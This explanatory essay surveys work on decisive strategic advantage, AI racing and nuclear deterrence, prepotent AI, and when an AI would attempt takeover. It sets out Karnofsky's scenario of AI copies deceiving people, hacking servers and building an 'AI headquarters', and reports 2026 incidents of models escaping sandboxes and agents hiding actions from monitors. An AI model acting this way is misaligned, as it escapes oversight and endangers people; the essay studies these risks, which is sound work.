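Capabilities also spread after a developer achieves them. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with enough chips can then run the model. A well-equipped government therefore never needs to be further behind the best closed model than the best open one is. It can often narrow the gap further by training its own model on the leading model's answers, a technique called distillation, or by stealing the weights. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a five-level scale of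 cybersecurity whose top level would withstand a determined attack by a well-resourced state. It reports that most people place AI companies at level two or three, and that no quick fix would get them to level four or five within a few months.

A gap between companies need not be a gap between countries. If the two best developers are both American, the distance between them does not affect the balance between the United States and China. Countries with equally good models may also differ greatly in power because one has more chips to run them on. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect national power to depend on both the capability of AI systems and the number of chips available to run them.

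Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied how earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity affected armies. Ding and Dafoe doubt that states can quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Even if a model can quickly design an excellent drone, a state still has to manufacture it in very large numbers, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

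Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the size of a lead in hypothetical capability levels instead of time. People who favour racing seem to think that at some level AI gives a DSA over anyone one level below. But perhaps no single step matters that much, and a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, the first country to reach any milestone gains little unless its rivals stay far behind.

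The kind of capability also matters. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review distinguishes a "broad" DSA (superiority in many fields) from a "tall" one (overwhelming superiority in a single important field). A modest overall lead might be enough for a tall DSA if it happened to produce, for example, a way to disable an opponent's communications. Another commenter suggests that an AI system controlling more than half of the world's economic output could probably conquer the rest by brute force. A smaller share might also be enough, but there is no agreed way to say how much smaller.

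### The case for a lead of months

In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the most influential case that a short lead could be decisive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes him saying that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI progress accelerates rapidly. In those months, the leader might go from AI systems roughly as capable as people to systems far more capable.

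The argument depends on AI systems taking over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a developer that builds one system capable of world-class AI research, which works a hundred times faster than a person, and runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, the developer would get through a decade of research in a year. A rival that started the same process six months later would be behind by five years of research at the old pace. If the new systems also found ways to speed up their own successors, the gap would grow. On the capability ladder, the leader might climb from level 15 to level 30 before its rivals had moved.

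This scenario avoids Kokotajlo's mistake only if the leader makes most of the relevant discoveries itself. If rivals can copy the results, they will accelerate too. The scenario also requires that further improvements do not become too difficult too soon. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard that as an open question, since growing returns from better algorithms might not make up for diminishing returns from more data and computing power. They add that a very fast acceleration would make it harder for the winner to keep control of its AI systems. If it lost control, no human group would hold the DSA.

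Katzke and Futerman (2024) conclude in *The Manhattan Trap* that a decisive lead would require an "extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability". They accept that a sudden leap is possible but doubt that a state could gain such a lead through steady improvement. Gradual advances would probably spread across borders, and a rival that was clearly losing would have years to spy on the project or attack it.

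### Could a lead defeat nuclear retaliation?

Katzke and Futerman's other condition is that the leader must be able to undermine nuclear deterrence. A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack to do unacceptable damage in return. This capability can protect even a country that would certainly lose a war. The United States might eventually win an all-out war against China, they write, but it isn't willing to risk losing a major city.

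*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* lists ways an attacker might avoid or withstand retaliation. The attacker might kill the leaders who would order the second strike, or exploit their known unwillingness to order it. It might destroy every land-based missile and missile submarine before they could fire. Or it might make the retaliation bearable by shooting down the missiles or sheltering its population.

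An attack on the weapons themselves would have to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has 300 warheads and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. On average three warheads would get through, and the chance of stopping all 300 would be only about 5 per cent. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, the attacker would need about a 99.965 per cent chance of stopping each warhead. Real failures would not be independent. A single successful attack on the system that transmits launch orders could stop every warhead at once, and a single submarine unknown to the attacker could defeat the plan. The attacker would also have to trust its estimate without ever having tested the plan under real conditions.

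Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage by whether nuclear deterrence survives. A state with "subnuclear dominance", the lower degree, could project power widely and subdue adversaries, but it could not safely threaten the survival of a nuclear-armed rival. It might gain this advantage with a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy another country's critical infrastructure, or with a new generation of drones. A state with a "strategic monopoly", the higher degree, overturns the nuclear balance and has the others at its mercy. In a world with several nuclear powers, only a strategic monopoly amounts to a DSA. A technological lead could therefore be long enough to win ordinary wars but too short, or of the wrong kind, to dominate the world.

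Hendrycks and colleagues mention three ways AI might provide the higher degree. Sensors could make the ocean "transparent" and reveal the position of submarines, AI systems could find every mobile missile launcher, and elaborate deceptions could leave an opponent unable to tell what was happening. Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, adds missile defence on an enormous scale. If robots built the factories, those factories might produce thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. He thought the advantage would hold "even against nuclear deterrents" and would let the leader destroy a rival's military power without taking significant casualties.

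Rivals could respond to each of these methods. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons so well that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome them. Missile defence has also proved difficult. The United States spent heavily on its Strategic Defense Initiative during the Cold War but never produced an impermeable shield, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that a DSA is possible, because its holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require many difficult technical conditions to hold at once.

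Such doubts rely on what people know about submarines, sensors and missiles. Rendall and colleagues take seriously a reply from Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who compare the powers of superintelligence to those traditionally ascribed to gods. On this view, humans trying to work out how such a system might disarm a nuclear power could be like gorillas trying to imagine how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a reason not to declare a strategic monopoly impossible, but it doesn't help determine whether the lead required would be closer to six months or sixty years.

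### Would the rivals wait?

A lead has to last until its holder can use it, and rivals who believe a DSA is coming have a motive to attack first. Strategists call an attack meant to stop an opponent from becoming stronger a preventive attack. Besides the early Cold War proposals to attack the Soviet Union, Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

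Katzke and Futerman argue that the belief that superintelligence would let its first owner defeat every nuclear deterrent makes a race to build it both attractive and dangerous. If China and Russia held this belief, they would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping it would not lead to all-out war. They would have to attack before the project finished.

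The United States could avoid this risk, they say, under any of three conditions. Its rivals might not understand the importance of superintelligence, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would lose its main reason to race. It might conceal its progress, but a project of the necessary size would show up in energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Or its rivals might expect to win, but only if the race were close, and then the United States would not have the lead it had hoped to use to work on safety. Espionage creates a similar difficulty, because rivals can keep up if they can steal the research and have more reason to attack if they can't.

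Hendrycks and colleagues think this vulnerability could keep the peace. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state that made a bid for strategic monopoly would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could start by bribing insiders or quietly corrupting a training run, then launch cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, and bomb the data centres if all else failed. Burying the data centres would not solve the problem, because construction would take three to five times as long, at enormous cost, and rivals could interfere before it was finished. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if every state understands this, none will get far enough ahead to dominate the others.

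Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would carry out such attacks. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, and politicians with no experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage. Bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looked harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if a rival's AI systems were visibly improving at an explosive rate. Rendall and colleagues also worry about Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

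Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that this kind of deterrence could delay AI progress but not stop it permanently. Better algorithms do not depend on any particular data centre, and they may eventually allow developers to build very powerful systems without huge concentrations of chips. If defences against cyberattacks improved, missiles might be the only remaining threat, which would make every suspicion more dangerous. A government might bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a new system there.

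The prospect of attack therefore affects the necessary lead by limiting the time a leader has to build up its advantage and by making rivals' beliefs matter more than the real balance of capabilities. A state could provoke a war by seeming to approach a DSA, even if its technology could never have delivered one.

### The arguments for and against racing

A government might still conclude that it must race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind this view: that developers can build artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon, that AGI will give a DSA to a party that controls it when its competitors do not, that a country's security depends on who gets that DSA, and that somebody else is racing or will. They define AGI as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. If all four assumptions are true, a state that holds back alone risks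 letting a rival decide its future.

The strength of the argument depends on how states rank the possible outcomes. The table gives the payoff to one state under each of three descriptions of the choice. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order within each row matters.

| Description of the choice | Both hold back | This state races alone | This state holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
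| The case for racing, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race, because a race increases the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff from racing alone, because winning may not bring a DSA. They say racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. But with their revised payoffs, a state still never does worse by racing. Racing gives it the same payoff as holding back if the other state holds back, and a higher one if the other races.

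Their case against racing therefore also depends on the claim that a state's decision affects what its rivals do. They argue that a state that races persuades its rivals that they must race too, while a state that holds back can use agreements or deterrence to discourage them. They decline to say what a state should do if it were certain that its opponent would race no matter what, because they consider such certainty unrealistic.

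Katzke and Futerman describe the race to build superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects the others to do the same. Racing could bring war, loss of control over the new systems, or the collapse of democracy at home, so even a state that races alone does badly. States would therefore need a reliable way to check that others are holding back more than they would need punishments for racing. But Katzke and Futerman also show how fear could lead a state to race anyway. Suppose the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it, while holding back carries a 20 per cent risk that China will build it and either lose control or gain a decisive military advantage. If American leaders consider these results equally bad, they will go ahead, even though their own project might end human life.

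Aschenbrenner answered the safety objection by arguing that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to make its systems safe, then offer its rivals a settlement that included non-interference and a share of the benefits. Rendall and colleagues find this plan implausible. It assumes that China would neither start a preventive war nor resist the settlement, or that the United States could disarm China without unacceptable losses. It also assumes that American leaders would want to use the lead for safety, but Rendall and colleagues see little sign of this in the Trump administration, which speaks of "global AI dominance".

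They also question the fourth assumption, that the race has already begun. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought it had not, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open. A year later, Rendall and colleagues are still unconvinced that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They note that the United States has allowed Nvidia to ship powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd for a country in an all-out race. But they warn that China may feel compelled to join a race if enough Americans insist that one is under way.

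Patell and Guest suggest that if the United States seemed likely to get a large lead anyway, it could promise not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other nations, and they examine how it might make the promise believable. A government that breaks a public promise damages its reputation. That risk may be enough to make it keep its word in an ordinary dispute, but the gains from world domination could far exceed the damage, and a government planning to break the promise would still have reason to make it. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. There is also a type shift problem, in which the people in charge may be replaced or may change their minds once they have overwhelming power. A stronger guarantee would make an attack difficult or impossible, but some ways of doing this depend on technology that does not yet exist.

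These problems are worst if the other countries are certain that the United States will get a DSA. Patell and Guest think real governments would be much less sure. They may doubt that a DSA is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to destroy them. A modest increase in their confidence might then be enough to prevent an attack. They may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise would only have to hold until then.

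## What would make an AI system unstoppable by all of humanity?

Even a state with a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) may be able to switch off its own AI systems. A prepotent system would have to withstand its builders as well as their enemies, so a lead over rivals is not enough to make a system prepotent. Critch and Krueger think prepotent AI is probably physically possible, because they see no reason why evolution would have made humans the best possible controllers of their environment. They give a list, which they don't claim is complete, of three kinds of capability that might be enough: technological autonomy, replication speed and social acumen.

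### Inventing, copying and persuading

Critch and Krueger call an AI system technologically autonomous if it could outperform the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals at new research and engineering. It might use this ability to build a prepotent system, or become prepotent itself by expanding its scientific work across the planet. People would then be like animals that cannot contend with the expansion of human industry.

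If everyone agreed to stop an AI system, they would probably begin by refusing to supply it. Technicians could walk out of its laboratories, power companies could disconnect it, and mines could stop shipping metal. This would defeat a system that produced only designs, because it would need people to build them, but not one whose own machines dug the ore, generated the power and made the repairs. To stop that system, people would have to attack its sites, and it might invent defences faster than they could invent weapons to overcome them.

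An AI system may need much less intelligence to become unstoppable through fast replication than through other means. A virus can kill a large animal by taking its cells apart to make copies of itself, and it only has to get past the immune system to do this. Critch and Krueger would count an AI system as prepotent if it could copy itself and consume the Earth's physical resources too quickly for people to intervene.

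People would try to isolate and destroy the copies of the AI system, as they do with germs in an epidemic. Suppose there are 1,000 copies at first, and people need fourteen days to notice them and organise a response. If the number doubles every month, they will face about 1,400 copies. If it doubles every day, they will face more than 16 million. Destroying 99.9 per cent of those would leave about 16,000, which could replace the lost copies in ten days.

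An AI system that grows by copying itself needs computers to run the copies. People own nearly all computers, and if all of humanity agreed, it could turn off every one it controlled. Machines that built more machines from raw materials would not have this weakness. Copying software quickly is therefore not enough for prepotence unless the copies can run somewhere people cannot reach.

A slow process can also get out of hand if nobody notices it in time. Critch and Krueger quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1960 imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Although the owner could switch the factory off at any time, he could go bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles he couldn't sell before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

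Social acumen is the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch and Krueger cite the Holocaust as a precedent, attributing it in large part to the influence of one person's words at a time of geopolitical unrest. But this capability fits their definition less easily than the other two. The unanimity condition assumes that everyone opposes the system, so the system could no longer rely on people it had persuaded, just as a dictator would lose power if all his followers turned against him at once.

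A persuasive system would therefore be prepotent only if people could not take back what it had persuaded them to give up, such as control of an automated weapons industry, or perhaps if it could break up their agreement to stop it before they finished acting. The definition doesn't specify how long that agreement lasts.

### Several hundred million copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without being much more capable than individual people. He claims they could do so by outnumbering people and controlling more resources. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He assumes that the systems coordinate with one another to overthrow humanity, and leaves aside why they would want to.

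Training an AI system takes far more computation than running it, and the argument relies on this difference. Karnofsky takes his estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He supposes that the first human-level system arrives around 2036 and can do any job that a person could do remotely from a computer. Training it would take 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running it would take 10^14 operations a second. With the amount of computation used for training, the developer could run one copy for 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running about 300 million copies for a year each.

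That is more than 1,000 times the number of people who work for Intel or Google, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the number to grow. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and they could research ways to run more copies on the same machines, which might soon bring their population into the billions. If each were as skilled as a highly paid scientist, software engineer or financial trader, their economy could be at least as big as the human one.

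The total depends heavily on both estimates. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, the developer could run about 30 million. If training had also used a hundredth of the computation, the number would fall to 300,000, which is closer to the staff of a large company than to the population of a rival civilisation. But Karnofsky did not choose his figures to maximise the total, and he notes that Cotra's central assumptions would give a higher one.

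### Where would the copies be safe?

All these copies would run on machines that people could unplug. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AI systems. They would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they could run servers, do research and build military equipment without being shut down.

He suggests several ways to get one. The AI systems could recruit human allies with threats, deception or sincere promises of good treatment after the takeover, and the allies could rent servers and buy land in their own names. The systems could also exploit security flaws in a company's computers to appear to work for the company while using its servers for themselves. If they already operated drones and other weapons, they might defend a piece of territory or make a deal with a government.

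Once established, a headquarters could pay for its own expansion. As many small countries have done, it could acquire enough weapons to make governments hesitate to attack it while the scale of the threat remained unclear. The AI systems could also move underground or spread across many sites.

A large population of AI copies would be harder to hide than a small one. Suppose one chip performs 10^15 operations a second, enough to run ten copies, and uses a kilowatt of electricity, including cooling. Then 300 million copies would need 30 million chips and 30 gigawatts, about the output of thirty large nuclear reactors. A million copies would need 100 megawatts and could run in what looks like an ordinary data centre. More efficient chips would reduce both power requirements.

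Karnofsky doesn't think people could protect themselves just by limiting how many AI systems they create. He borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's description of a world where most computers are not yet running human-level AI: "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." In that world, a single escaped system could break into some computers, copy itself, recruit a few people and use its earnings to rent more computers. To outsiders, this might look like an investment firm renting servers.

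Karnofsky argues that AI systems could threaten humanity without bodies of their own, because they could operate robots and pay people. He compares them to an enormous population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to destroy our civilisation over the internet. Most people would worry about such attackers even if the attackers could never come to Earth.

Others object that many companies and governments will have AI systems, which will keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this won't help if the systems coordinate against humans, because the total strength of AI systems compared with that of humans would then decide the outcome. That follows if the systems coordinate, but it isn't evidence that they would. If half of them stayed loyal to their users, their strength would count on the human side. The 300 million conspiring systems would also have to hide their plan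 from the people monitoring them, and a single system could ruin the plan by reporting it.

Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he is not confident that people would act on them in time. In human revolutions, people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to act together and win. The AI systems in his scenario mostly behave well while they wait for such a chance, so the world would not stop using AI over scattered cases of theft or deception.

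His conclusion sounds like a claim of prepotence, because in it the AI systems defeat the combined forces of the entire world. But under the unanimity condition they would lose their human allies, who would hand over the keys, stop paying for electricity and reveal where the servers were. The AI systems would become prepotent only when their headquarters could survive without human help, which might be long after they became strong enough to beat a divided world.

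### Becoming prepotent after release

Critch and Krueger describe how developers might fail to notice that a system had become prepotent after its release. The developers might receive too little information about what the system was doing, overlook the information they had, or not understand what it implied. The system might also behave in ways that hid its abilities, even without any intention to deceive, because developers who reject systems that seem dangerous may end up selecting ones that seem safer than they are.

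An AI system could become unstoppable without changing, because prepotence depends on what people can do. A war that destroyed people's resources and ability to cooperate could have this effect, as could a slow loss of skill. Critch and Krueger suggest that people might become physically and mentally weaker if machines did most human work, and they recommend monitoring abilities such as literacy, numeracy and attention span to detect any widespread decline.

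Critch and Krueger also say that an economy of autonomous corporations could become prepotent. These corporations would eventually run mines, oil wells and forests as well as factories. If they could keep the economy growing without people, humans would have nothing to offer in trade and would lose their influence over it. For the economy to be prepotent, people would also have to be unable to seize the mines or blow them up, even if they all agreed to act.

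### When stopping would be ruinous

People can become so dependent on AI systems that they have a very strong reason not to stop them, even though they have the power to. Suppose AI systems run the electricity grid, hospitals and food distribution, and few people remember how to do these jobs. Everyone could still agree to switch the systems off, but millions might die as a result.

Critch and Krueger's definition of prepotence counts an AI system as stoppable no matter how much people would lose by stopping it. Their category of extinctive AI confirms this reading, since it includes extinctions that people had the power to prevent all along. People could therefore be trapped with a technology that is not prepotent, because they would lose too much by stopping it.

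But stopping AI systems can be impossible if the shutdown would do enough harm. If people needed eight months to restore food distribution without AI and had stocks for only three, they would have to turn the systems back on or starve. The definition doesn't settle whether humanity "could" stop something by dying in the attempt, although it would be strange to call that control. In such a world, prepotence might depend on the size of the grain reserves and the number of people trained to operate the grid by hand. A shutdown would also do harm in a conflict like the one Karnofsky describes, because people who switched off their own AI systems would lose the work those systems did, and the AI headquarters could then overtake them.

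Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They sort such events into three categories. A "deviation" does less than about $1.4 billion of damage, a threshold adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. "Bounded loss of control" is more severe, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict loss of control" is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

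The ruinous shutdown fits well under bounded loss of control. Prepotence doesn't fit any category exactly, because people might survive a transformation they could never stop. That outcome would be too permanent to count as bounded loss of control and not deadly enough to count as strict loss of control. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their analysis because its nature is uncertain.

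### The evidence from 2026

Nobody can safely test whether all of humanity could stop a particular AI system, so the available evidence comes from tests of specific abilities and from occasions when developers halted their own systems.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to track dangerous capabilities. Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here’s why it matters* explains that "High" is for AI that could make existing threats worse, and "Critical" is for AI that could devise new ways to cause serious harm. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said that with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in multiple well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human guidance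 at every stage.

Karnofsky's escaped system would need this ability to break into its first servers. It would also need a separate ability to keep running after people discovered it. Researchers disagree about which abilities matter. For example, Stix and colleagues report a dispute over whether a system must be able to copy itself to pose the risks associated with autonomous replication.

OpenAI also stopped some of its own work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where developers test a model. On the same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited its agents' July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, along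 with early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level.

In September, another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, after blocking their internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company had also stopped running its frontier models internally. OpenAI says in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that it restarted both training and internal use 11 days after the pause began.

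These pauses show that a leading developer could still halt its most advanced systems when it chose to. But they were about the easiest case possible, because OpenAI was stopping its own work on computers it controlled. It didn't need a rival's agreement or have to find copies elsewhere. An 11-day pause in training also doesn't test whether people could shut down a system they depend on, because hospitals and power stations don't rely on models still in training.

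OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws, and that the agents found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. This assurance is fairly weak because a more capable agent might still be able to do so with effort.

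Two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The company has also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to launch Astra with tougher safeguards after rogue agent incident* reports that it is now developing "automated shutdown capabilities", which could matter if agents acted faster than their supervisors.

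### What company thresholds leave out

A threshold such as "Critical" measures what a model can do. Prepotence also depends on how everyone else could respond, which a test of the model alone can't reveal. The same hacking ability would be less dangerous if engineers repaired security flaws within hours and every data centre had rehearsed an emergency shutdown, and more dangerous if the world were at war. OpenAI could give Astra the same rating in both situations because the model's abilities would be the same.

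In 2025, Stix and colleagues compared several companies' thresholds for AI systems' ability to do AI research. One of Anthropic's thresholds was that a system could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's was that a system had been used to speed up AI development substantially. Neither company framed its threshold in terms of losing control of AI, and the two would be hard to put on a common scale.

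Companies also usually assess abilities one at a time. A system might be below the limits for hacking and persuasion, yet be able to talk an employee into giving it a password and then use it to disable the alarms. Stix and colleagues found no agreement on how to assess such combinations. They doubt anyone can yet determine the exact level at which a given ability creates a realistic danger of losing control.

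### The "state of vulnerability"

Stix and colleagues therefore consider the conditions in which people use a model as well as the model itself. They say society is in a "state of vulnerability" when a sufficiently advanced AI system has enough capabilities, resources and access to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. Society is also in this state if the system lacks some of the resources or access but could obtain them by itself.

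An AI system's access can be divided into affordances and permissions. Affordances are the means of acting that its environment provides, such as an internet connection or an email account. Permissions are the actions it has authority to take. For instance, a system might be able to read a social media site without having permission to post there. The risk also depends on the setting and the task. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army poses a different risk from one that helps the same army select targets.

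Two copies of the same model can pose very different risks. If one summarises reports on an isolated computer and the other manages cloud accounts and can create new credentials, any test of the underlying model gives the same result for both. An auditor could tell them apart by listing each copy's accounts, connections and powers. Stix and colleagues recommend giving each system only the access its task requires, but they expect commercial and strategic pressure to gradually weaken such limits.

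This makes the state of vulnerability easier to measure than prepotence, at least in part. An organisation can count how many of its systems control essential infrastructure and how many can act without human approval. It can't count the access a system might gain by deceiving its users or exploiting an unknown flaw, and to estimate that access it would again have to estimate the system's capabilities. Stix and colleagues acknowledge they do not know when society would cross the threshold. The state also covers bounded loss of control, so society could enter it while people could still stop every AI system in use.

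Once society is in this state, they argue, a malfunction is enough to trigger the loss of control. It might be misalignment, in which a system's goals differ from what people intended, or an ordinary fault. Their example is a rare string of text that caused older OpenAI models to explain the word "distribute" when users asked what the string meant. But most faults of this kind would make a system less effective. It is hard to see how they would lead even a system with very wide access to seize a power grid, so only some malfunctions could be triggers.

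Stix and colleagues conclude that a loss of control is very likely to happen eventually, because nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction. But the lack of a guarantee isn't enough to support this conclusion, which also depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of a disaster stayed at 1 per cent a year, society would have about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a century without one. If the chance started at 1 per cent and halved each year, society would have about a 98 per cent chance of avoiding disaster forever. Better safeguards might reduce the risk like this, but they would have to improve faster than people handed over control, since Stix and colleagues point out that the risk changes whenever a system gains new abilities or access.

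## Which threshold matters for a takeover by AI?

An AI takeover requires a motive as well as the means. An AI system can do great harm by malfunctioning, but it can't seize power without trying to. Neither a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) nor prepotence includes a motive. However, a system's chance of winning affects whether it has any reason to try, which is why much of the early writing on AI takeover starts from a system that already has a DSA.

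### The argument from an easy victory

Carlsmith reconstructs this argument in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Suppose a superintelligent AI system could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. The risk of failure would not deter it, because it would almost certainly succeed. It could also avoid doing anything it strongly dislikes. If it objects to lying, for example, it can probably find a way to win without lying. It only has to prefer having control of the world to not having it, and control is useful for almost any goal. Bostrom discusses a system that is given the task of making a single paperclip and takes over the world to make extra sure that it has succeeded.

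As Carlsmith points out, this assumes slightly more than a DSA, which requires only one way of winning. A system might be certain to win by releasing a plague but have no other workable plan. If it were unwilling to kill people, it would have a DSA but no reason to use it. Carlsmith expects such cases to be uncommon, because a system that can win easily can probably overcome many kinds of obstacle and so will have several plans to choose from.

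He is less sure that a system could always find a way around its inhibitions, as in the usual worry that an AI trained not to lie would find some form of deception that it did not classify as lying. Developers who could reliably give a system one inhibition could give it many, against manipulation, hacking and anything else that people would object to at the time. Together these might rule out most ways of taking over. The argument from an easy victory is strongest if developers can't reliably give systems such inhibitions.

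### When victory is not easy

If a system might fail to seize power, whether it would try depends on more than how useful power would be to it. Carlsmith proposes comparing its best plan for seizing power with its best alternative.

Some systems would never weigh seizing power against the alternatives. To do so, a system has to be able to plan, act on its plans, stick to them, and think of seizing power as an option. It also has to care about results far enough in the future for the power to be useful. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into other computers, even if the extra computing power would help. Carlsmith expects future systems to meet most of these conditions by default, because companies want AI that can run a business or carry out a research project, and such work requires planning towards distant results.

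He illustrates the comparison with an employee who is thinking of hacking into her company's payment system. The pay-out, if she succeeds, is about $10 million and a life abroad under a false identity. The path to it involves lying and stealing. She has about an even chance of failing, and might go to prison if she does. Her best alternative is to keep her job. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she minds lying and stealing, how much she fears failure, and how happy she is at work.

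A simple formula can combine these factors, although Carlsmith doesn't assume that AI systems calculate in this way. Let *p* be the chance of success, *V* the value of the pay-out to the system, *c* how much it dislikes the path, *L* the value of failing, and *N* the value of its best alternative. An attempt is worthwhile if

*p*(*V* − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*L* > *N*.

If success is better than failure, the chance of success must therefore exceed (*N* − *L*) / (*V* − *c* − *L*). The table applies this to four AI systems with invented values.

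| AI system | Pay-out (*V*) | Dislike of path (*c*) | Failure (*L*) | Best alternative (*N*) | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong motive, much to lose | 100 | 10 | −100 | 50 | More than 79 per cent |
| Weak motive, free choice of path | 51 | 0 | −100 | 50 | More than 99.3 per cent |
| Strong motive, strong inhibitions | 100 | 60 | −100 | 50 | No chance is high enough |
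| Strong motive, nothing to lose | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Any chance above zero |

The argument from an easy victory concerns a system with a weak motive. The system slightly prefers ruling the world to its present situation, which is enough to make it act only if it is almost certain to win. With a 98 per cent chance of success, it would do better to hold back. A decisive strategic advantage that would probably work is therefore not enough to show that a system with any motive, however weak, would attempt a takeover. The weaker the motive, the closer to certain success has to be, unless the system would lose little by failing.

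A system with nothing to lose is at the other extreme. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* imagines AI systems that want to make paperclips. If they did so openly, people would quickly modify them or shut them down, so they can only hope to make many paperclips by rebelling. Such systems have little reason not to rebel, even if they will probably fail. Forethought recommends that companies consider training AI systems to be risk-averse, which it regards as a broad target and easy to reward accurately. But risk aversion gives a system no reason to obey people if obeying would leave it no better off than a failed rebellion.

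Developers can work on a system's motives or on its options, and Carlsmith thinks the debate has concentrated too much on doing one of these perfectly, so that the system is either trustworthy with unlimited power or unable to do harm however bad its motives are. Societies prevent crime by doing some of both, making theft difficult and teaching children that it is wrong. In terms of the formula, developers could reduce *p* with better security, strengthen the inhibitions in *c*, or increase *N* by giving the system more of what it wants for behaving well. They could also make failure worse for the system, but Carlsmith urges great caution about that for both ethical and practical reasons.

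### Global vulnerability

Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI agent would have a DSA if AI progress were extremely fast. His best guess is that even a system just capable enough to count as superintelligent could easily break through today's best containment. But by the time such a system arrived, slightly weaker AI systems would already have tested the methods for monitoring it and improved cybersecurity, and rival companies would have powerful systems of their own.

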